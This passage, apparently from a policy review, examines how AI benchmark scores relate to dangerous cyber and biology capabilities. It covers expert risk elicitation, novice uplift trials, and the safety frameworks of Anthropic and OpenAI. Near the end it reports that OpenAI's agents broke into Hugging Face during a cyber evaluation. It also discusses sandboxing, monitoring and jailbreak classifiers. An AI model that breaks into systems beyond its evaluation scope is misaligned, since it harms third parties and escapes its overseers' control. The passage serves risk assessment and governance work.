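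AISI's gap of four to seven months also applies only to cyber. A downloadable model could be further behind in biology, or not behind at all. Results can differ even within cyber. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was better at developing exploits than any other downloadable model they had tested, but it was far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. The article suggests that this may be partly due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If so, a distilled model's general score could overstate its hacking skill, because the model would learn mainly what those answers covered.

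The right trigger also depends on what it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats rivalry between states separately from terrorism. States might sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The aim with terrorists is to keep "weaponizable AI capabilities" out of their hands, and the main examples are AI hackers and AI virologists.

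A measure of general ability is relevant to the first problem, because the fear is that one state will gain an advantage in almost everything. For the second problem, misuse, a specific capability is a better threshold. A terrorist who wants help with a virus doesn't need a model that is also good at law and mathematics, so a government that waited for AGI before restricting access could act years too late. It could also restrict a very general model that gave no useful help with weapons.

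### One model that doesn't fit the pattern

A correlation describes a group of models, whereas a developer has to decide about one. Suppose 25 models have exactly the same order in general ability and in hazardous knowledge. A biology company then trains a 26th model that is the worst of all in general ability but the best in hazardous knowledge. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

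where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The new model has a difference of 25, and it shifts each of the others by one place. This gives Σd² = 25² + 25 = 650, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 650) / (26 × 675) ≈ 0.78

The most dangerous model has the lowest general score, yet the correlation is still 0.78, only a little below the 0.81 that Ren and colleagues found for chemistry. A trigger based on the general score would clear the most dangerous model first.

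Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained on biological sequences might be unable to answer a history question or write a working program, which would lower its general score without making it any safer.

Filtering causes the opposite error. If a developer removes hazardous biology from the training data, or uses unlearning to remove the knowledge later, the model can remain excellent at everything else. Its general score would then trigger safeguards against a capability it may no longer have. Developers of unlearning methods want to remove hazardous knowledge without reducing other abilities, so the better their methods work, the less a general score will reveal about that knowledge. Only a test in the hazardous subject can show whether the removal succeeded and whether somebody could restore the knowledge with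 a little training.

### A general screen followed by tagged tasks

General scores can't completely replace tagged tasks, because somebody has to decide which general score should act as the trigger. Even if general scores correlate highly with dangerous capabilities, testers have to run dangerous-capability tests on at least some models to find the score at which the danger starts.

Evaluators don't have to run the tagged tasks on every model. Suppose developers release 500 models in a year, a general screen costs $500 per model, and a full set of tagged tasks costs $200,000 per model. Running the full set on every model would cost $100 million. If the screen clears 450 models, the total falls to $10.25 million ($250,000 for the screen and $10 million for the other 50 models). These figures are invented, but the saving is large whenever most models are far below the threshold.

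The screen would not spare the leading developers any testing, because each of their new flagship models would exceed any sensible trigger and go straight to the tagged tasks.

If a general capability score decides which models take the tagged tasks, it will miss any model that reaches a dangerous-capability threshold while its general score is still below the trigger. Better tagged tasks don't help, because the model never takes them. If the general score sends 90% of dangerous models to the tagged tasks, and the tasks identify 95% of those, the two stages together catch 85.5% (0.9 × 0.95). Perfect tagged tasks would raise this only to 90%.

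Lowering the trigger would catch some of the missed models, but it wouldn't reliably catch the biology company's model. METR's third condition would, because it requires full testing for any model with special chemical or biological training, regardless of its scores. The same rule should apply to special training in hacking. Since the rule depends on developers being honest about their training data, the screen should also include a few tagged tasks from each dangerous subject. METR's second condition does roughly this, and it might catch a specialised model whose developer didn't disclose the training.

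The screen also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. After a publicly downloadable model passes, anyone can train it further on virology papers or hacking exercises, and the result may be a dangerous model that nobody has screened.

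## Testing whether a score says anything about harm

A developer that has run the general screen and the tagged tasks knows, at best, that its model has reached a threshold, but doesn't know how much more likely an attack has become. Researchers have studied how reaching a threshold relates to risk mainly by asking experts what a given score would mean for an attack, and by giving people a model and measuring what they could do with it.

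### Asking experts about one step of an attack

SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, made the most direct attempt with a pilot study in March 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which a criminal gang sends carefully targeted emails to employees of a very large American company. Once inside, the gang installs malware, moves through the network and steals data or money, or demands a ransom. The pilot covered only the malware step.

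The researchers described what the gang's model could do using Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from hacking competitions. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, using each task's first solve time, and chose five with times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each of the five, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the gang was to build working malware if this was the hardest task its model could solve. They told the experts to assume that the gang had already got in by email and could use all of the model's abilities. They also gave the experts a starting point of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated for a gang without a model.

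The experts read about a task, wrote down an estimate, discussed it for five minutes and then revised it. In this form of expert elicitation, the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence rather than produce agreement, and the researchers average the revised estimates.

The experts put the gang's chance of success at 30–35% with the models of that time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

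Very few people produced these figures. The researchers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. They then excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the averages for the three hardest tasks come from five people. Those five worked in two separate groups, which came to very different conclusions. These are the averages of their final estimates:

| First solve time of the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
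|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

In the fourth task, the player must break out of a deliberately restricted Python program. The three experts in group A gave final estimates of 60%, 55% and 60%, and the two in group B both gave 33%. Group A thought many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such a hard problem would help them a lot. Group B thought competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many problems that affect each other. They added that few people know how to use a model effectively for this kind of work.

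The discussions probably made the split look sharper than it was. The experts in group A initially said 55%, 40% and 60%, and those in group B said 35% and 32%. The expert who said 40% was closer to both members of group B than to either colleague in group A, but moved up to 55% after talking to those colleagues. That expert might have moved down if placed in group B.

A developer's cut score would depend heavily on which group's estimates it used. If it wanted to act once the gang's chance of success reached 50%, it would act when a model solved the fourth task under group A's estimates, but under group B's it would not have to act even if the model solved all five.

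The experts also doubted that first solve time was a good measure of difficulty. Group A's average was slightly lower for the third task than for the second, although the fastest team had taken almost three times as long to solve the third. One member of the group considered the third task more tedious than creative and therefore less relevant to malware.

Several experts also asked for details the scenario left out, such as how well the company defended itself, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the task reliably or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that participants had answered with different assumptions. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

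### From one step to a year's damage

In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for estimating an entire risk instead of a single step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
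3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be at different scores.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

For cyberattacks, the calculation is

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

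Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 gangs, 25 attempts each, a 2% success rate and $600,000 per success, the expected damage rises to $36 million, 3.6 times as much, though no single figure has more than doubled. A benchmark of hacking tasks mostly helps estimate the success rate, which accounts for only part of that increase.

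Murray and colleagues want developers to be able to make claims such as "if a model scores above X, we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". They designed the method for all four systemic risks in the EU Code, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. For biology, they mention Righetti and Halstead's estimates of how much the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI changed what people are able to do. In one example, AI increases the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. A benchmark maker would still have to find out which score, if any, corresponds to such an increase.

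Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a leading state that steals weapons designs. They divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplied together the chances of success at each step. For the baseline, they relied on incident records, mostly from before attackers used AI widely, and had an expert check every scenario.

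As well as Cybench, they used BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes in which companies pay people to report them. A model has to detect, exploit or repair each one. BountyBench has no first solve times, so a language model ranked the tasks by difficulty, and a security expert checked part of the ranking.

Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

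The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Each result uses only one expert's values, so if an expert is pessimistic about both the number of attacks and the damage, those two estimates stay together instead of being mixed with other experts' estimates.

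### What the nine scenarios suggest

The researchers represented the best AI of autumn 2025 with two models' scores, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At that level, estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was substantially higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

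The largest increase with the AI of that time was for the amateur email fraud, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering. The simulated experts justified their estimates by saying that models can already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. This reasoning doesn't depend on any Cybench result, so the increase for email fraud is hardly evidence that Cybench scores predict harm.

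Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation generated by the simulated experts was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This may be true, but part of the fall seems to come from how the estimates represented uncertainty. The baselines included a small chance of very large values, while the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical.

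For example, suppose the baseline is a 90% chance of a $1 million loss and a 10% chance of a $50 million loss, which averages $5.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI will double the typical loss to $2 million, but forgets the rare large one, gives an average of $2 million. The estimated risk falls by about two-thirds, even though the estimator expects the typical attack to become worse.

### Where the estimates are least certain

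The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success at each step. They also disagreed more about those amounts as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. But a test of hacking skill also gives the least information about these amounts.

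The simulated experts agreed fairly well with the humans on probabilities, with an average difference within 6%. Their estimates of the other quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these quantities are multiplied together, halving the figures for attackers, attempts and damage would reduce the total to an eighth. In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates to compare with.

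Some answers were odd. One human expert gave a value a third as large as the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

The scenarios also leave out how defenders might respond and assume that attackers can get around a model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers, but publish them so that experts can see which figure they disagree about. This is an advantage over phrases such as "significantly help", because a critic can replace one estimate and recalculate the total.

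But nobody compared the estimates with actual attacks, so the papers can't show whether the experts and the language model were right about what a score means. In biology, one group of researchers did collect forecasts and then measure the outcome.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest laboratory trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of summer 2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The trial lasted eight weeks, with a four-hour session every weekday, and the people assessing the results didn't know who had used a model.

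The participants worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers.

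Four people with a model completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without one (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the model greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The model group seemed to do somewhat better on the individual tasks. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group had got that far.

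Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that using an AI model multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with an AI model, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been if more people had succeeded.

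Before the trial, biology experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core sequence. Both figures were too high, and the one for the model group was about five times the actual result. The interval for the model group's true success rate is about 2% to 13%, which excludes 27%. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out the forecasters' view that a model would roughly double the success rate.

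This is a reason to be cautious about SaferAI's method, which depends on similar forecasts. Cybersecurity experts might forecast better, because they see real attacks much more often than anyone sees novices making viruses. But nobody has checked their estimates of a gang's chance of success, so it would be unwise to trust those estimates to within ten percentage points.

### Why good answers did not become good experiments

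By the time of the trial, a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why such scores didn't lead to many more successful experiments. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert may notice a wrong answer that a novice might miss. A novice also may not know what to ask.

The models were also unreliable on one of the tasks, assembling DNA. They often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials for it, though they gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Participants with a model sent their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

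Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so poor use of the models probably doesn't fully explain the results.

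Hong and colleagues made some of the work easier than it would be in practice by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into tasks, so completing the core sequence didn't show that someone could make a dangerous virus at home. But the models are now more than a year old, and people may have got better at using them. The team cautions against treating its result as a worst case for the best models.

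### Novices at a computer

The results look very different when novices do biology tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no science or engineering background and answered written questions, alternating between having a model and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, with or without a model.

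Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

- at 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053
- multiplied by 4.16, they become about 0.22
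- odds of 0.22 correspond to an accuracy of 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 18%

Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times. The effect is still large, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the odds ratio isn't directly comparable with the laboratory trial's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates.

On questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. Models working alone often did better than people who could use them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with access to models. The novices may have rejected correct answers or asked for the wrong kind of help.

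On one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues think the models gave no advantage because everyone had received the scientific paper that contained the method. If so, the models may have helped on the other sets mainly by finding the right source, which would be less useful to someone who already had it.

These results show that an untrained user can gain most of a model's benchmark ability. They are much weaker evidence about harm, because the outcome was again a score on benchmark tasks. The review suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, and the two trials are consistent with this. But the trials also differed in their participants, the length of their tasks and how they measured success, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in their results comes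 from the laboratory work itself.

### Earlier trials and newer models

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several older human studies. Two were laboratory trials with only eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift. In the other, results were slightly better with AI, but the trial was too small to support a conclusion. A planning exercise with 15 teams found no significant difference between teams with a model and teams with only the internet.

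By contrast, in a controlled trial of Anthropic's Claude 4 models with human participants, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials on acquiring biological weapons contributed to its decision to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Opus 4.

There is little comparable evidence from newer models. The November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, describes a small planning trial. Novices used either Kimi K3 or an early version of Reflection's model Beam to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and the researchers checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. The results were not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

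Unlike the other trials, the comparison with Kimi K3 tests whether Beam helps people more than a model they can already download. If people do equally well with both, releasing Beam may add little risk, but both models could still help a novice far more than the internet does. Reflection reports that laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage.

Automation may also make the participants' manual skills less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on biology tasks that require software as well as biological knowledge, and leading models match or exceed experts on it. In one laboratory test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that made a liquid-handling robot assemble DNA. A novice with such a robot wouldn't need to learn to pipette well. But one success doesn't show how reliably this works, and a novice would still need access to the robot and materials.

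### What the trials show about benchmark scores

Only four of 77 users completed the work in the laboratory trial. This is good evidence that expert-level scores on written tests don't guarantee a large improvement in what novices can do in the lab.

With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. A developer therefore can't cite its result as evidence that models give no help.

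Neither large trial tested whether a higher score means more uplift. Participants in both trials (Hong and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) could choose among the leading models and switch between them. The trials therefore compared people who had models with people who didn't, whereas setting a cut score requires comparing models that score differently. The two Claude 4 ratios come closest to that comparison, and the stronger model did give more uplift, but two points are too few for a reliable curve.

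The trials also measure only one of the quantities in SaferAI's calculation, the chance that a person succeeds. A model that doesn't improve that chance could still increase harm by persuading more people to try. A model could also make novices much better at laboratory work without any of them wanting to use that skill for an attack.

### What would narrow the gap most

Trials with people would probably narrow the gap most, provided they compared several models with different benchmark scores. For cyberattacks, researchers could recruit people with modest technical skills and randomly assign them no model, a weak one or a strong one. Everyone would attack a simulated network such as The Last Ones. If 5% succeeded with no model, 10% with the weak one and 50% with the strong one, researchers would have some evidence for placing a cut score between the two models' scores. If all three groups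 did about equally well, a developer would have good reason to doubt that the score matters for such attackers.

A trial like this would test the main point on which SaferAI's two groups of experts disagreed, which was whether a gang could put a model's puzzle-solving skill to practical use. It would also be easier to run than a laboratory trial, because the targets would be simulated computers that the researchers could reset for each participant.

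A trial would still need many participants if few people succeed at the task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a standard two-group trial needs roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers can reduce this number by choosing tasks that more people complete, or by measuring how far each person gets. They also have to work quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and there were newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026.

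For some cyberattacks, a person may soon add very little. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over Zero Energy without help, so a novice with unrestricted access to it might only need to start it and choose a target. This weakens group B's argument that few people know how to use a model well. The skill also extends beyond simulations, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. But trials would still be important where a human has to do part of the work, as in biology, or where real defenders might stop the attack.

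Writing better threat models is the easiest improvement and should come before any trial. SaferAI's experts might have given more consistent answers if the scenario had stated the company's defences, the gang's skills and the time available. Researchers could also use a precise scenario to decide whom to recruit and what to count as success. But experts who agreed on every detail of the scenario could still disagree about how much the model would help.

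More tasks of the same kind would probably help least. The experts in the pilot were told in the question what the model could do, but they disagreed about what that meant, and more competition puzzles wouldn't have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues reached the same conclusion. New tasks are worthwhile when they test a neglected step, such as deceiving an employee, or when they resemble a real attack more closely, as AISI's ranges do.

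Only incident data concern harm that actually happened. If someone forecasts that AI will multiply losses from a kind of attack by ten, and losses stay level for several years, something in the forecast is wrong. The data would be most useful for estimating the number of attackers and the damage per attack, which a trial can't measure and the experts disagreed about most.

But the records are poor, because attackers rarely report their failures and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Losses also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A report that Murray and colleagues cite found that ransomware payments fell by about 36% in one year, which could have hidden a substantial increase due to AI. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the past risk, but it leaves researchers with almost no data for comparing one model's score with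 another's.

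## Attaching safeguards to a level

Developers have to decide how to protect each new model, even though nobody can yet calculate how much harm a given score would lead to. After declaring that a model has reached a level, a developer can add two kinds of safeguard. Security measures make the model's weights harder to steal. Deployment measures limit what people can get from the model, for example by filtering requests or checking who customers are.

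### What the schemes require

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2024) came closest to linking levels to mitigations in the way Morris and colleagues had in mind. It required the ASL-3 security and deployment standards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was sufficiently below this threshold, it would treat the model as having reached it.

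The security standard covered theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's employees, but not by a state that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its staff for this work. The deployment standard called for several layers of defence. In Anthropic's early plans, for example, a small, cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model for detailed analysis.

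The policy specified which standards applied, but people still had to judge whether Anthropic met them. Testers had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision.

The four schemes now compare as follows, with the older Anthropic version included for contrast:

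| Scheme | What it fixes in advance | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Both ASL-3 standards at the CBRN threshold, even if Anthropic is only unable to clear the model | Whether the safeguards meet the standards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at both weapons thresholds | Most safeguards at the other two thresholds |
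| OpenAI, second version (April 2025) | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Which safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A recommended security level for each Critical Capability Level, and a safety case before release | Whether the safety case is convincing |
| EU Code (July 2025) | An assessment of each systemic risk, and a report to the EU's AI Office | How much risk the developer accepts, and which safeguards reduce it enough |

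The EU Code is the only one of these frameworks that a company can't rewrite. A developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must add safeguards to any model that fails them or hold that model back.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic's plans at that threshold include ambitious research projects on security and complete logs of critical development work. The company doesn't commit to reaching the recommended security level on its own.

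### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this requirement.

Anthropic argues that the risk depends on every developer. In its view, if only the careful developers pause, careless ones will determine how fast AI development proceeds, and those that paused will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

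The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, but only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It then delays until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

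If a rival is instead three months behind and its safeguards are poor or unknown, Anthropic has no significant lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful, so neither commitment applies. This may well be the usual situation in a close race, and safeguards matter a great deal in it.

Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company can. A more useful restraint is that both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risk that other developers already create.

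According to thezvi, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Their complaint seems fair, because the old requirement to pause did not depend on what competitors did. It is harder to say whether keeping that requirement would have made anyone safer, since that depends on whether other developers would have slowed down too.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. It had ruled out the CBRN threshold for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. Under version 2 of the policy, this uncertainty was enough to require the protections, although Anthropic had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

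The doubt came from test results. In the human trial described earlier, Opus 4 gave people considerably more help than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also had a practical reason to be cautious with Opus 4, since it wanted to operate and improve the protections before it was certain they were necessary.

The main deployment measure was a set of classifiers, models that check requests and answers for dangerous material about CBRN weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. For security, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights, so a thief would need longer to copy the weights and would be easier to catch.

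Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded answers, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. This argument is reasonable, since a novice who wants a weapon is unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer. But the company changed the standard just before it had to meet it, and outsiders cannot know whether it would have met the old one.

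### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity was also a precaution. The model had passed OpenAI's own tests but failed Irregular's more realistic ones, so the scores didn't establish whether it had reached that level.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, monitored its use automatically and took action against accounts that appeared to be misusing it. Security professionals could apply for fuller access after an identity check. The same model with the same scores therefore had different safeguards for different customers, and a tag can't reflect this difference.

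### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating has much heavier consequences than a High one, because the company must halt further development of the model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it determined that Astra had reached that level.

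The test scores supported the rating but didn't prove it. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench covered only known flaws, while the Critical level also requires finding unknown ones. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are consistent with the rating, but they come from a single network.

OpenAI also had to consider what its agents had done at Hugging Face in July, which it says showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain very capable models. It cut its training systems off from the live internet and now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. These safeguards address the threat that the model might attack someone while still in training, which the definition of Critical barely mentions.

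The public version of Astra refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra computing is ongoing and grows with the amount of work the models do.

While OpenAI rewrites its framework, it has been adding requirements outside the old one. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. In November, it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before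 release.

### A threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a fourth case, and it isn't based on a dangerous-capability test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal work. METR estimated that the models' benchmark scores, taken from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold is a doubling, so the estimate was just below it and the interval included it.

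On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing to American financial regulators, which bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, saying it didn't think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the declaration is about the company's research.

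However, the difference between the company and a model crossing the threshold affects the safeguards. Several duties in version 3.4, including the commitment to match careful competitors, apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. If the company crosses it but none of its models do, those duties may not apply yet. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is in the lead is broader because it also covers models the company will imminently develop.

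Anthropic had already completed one of the plans attached to this threshold, a promise to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers.

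At the end of November, Anthropic took two steps that version 3.4 of its policy didn't require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In an essay, chief executive Dario Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training for its next model from November to January. A reader who looked up the threshold in the policy would not have found either step.

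### Why the same level can need different safeguards

A capability level describes what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who has it, what it is connected to and how closely anyone supervises it. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns that capability thresholds alone may miss such factors. Morris and colleagues saw this in 2023. A few paragraphs after proposing the tagged tasks, Morris and colleagues introduced six Levels of Autonomy, which describe how people and an AI system divide the work:

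| Level of Autonomy | Who does what | Example | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | the person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1, Tool | the person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | checking grammar | people lose skills |
| 2, Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarising documents | too much trust, targeted manipulation |
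| 3, Collaborator | both set goals and share tasks as equals | learning chess by playing against an AI | emotional attachment to an AI, rapid social change |
| 4, Expert | the AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | scientific discovery | mass loss of jobs |
| 5, Agent | the AI works on its own | a fully autonomous personal assistant | misalignment, concentration of power |

A more capable system makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but the developer and the users decide whether to allow them. A company with a model that could run its network alone might still use it only as a consultant. This would be less convenient, but it would avoid the risk of the model shutting down the wrong server.

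The matrix of AGI levels does not include autonomy. Tagged tasks would link each position in the matrix to a capability, but the safeguards would still depend on how people use the system. Anyone carrying out the proposal would therefore have to record the level of autonomy separately for every product built on the model.

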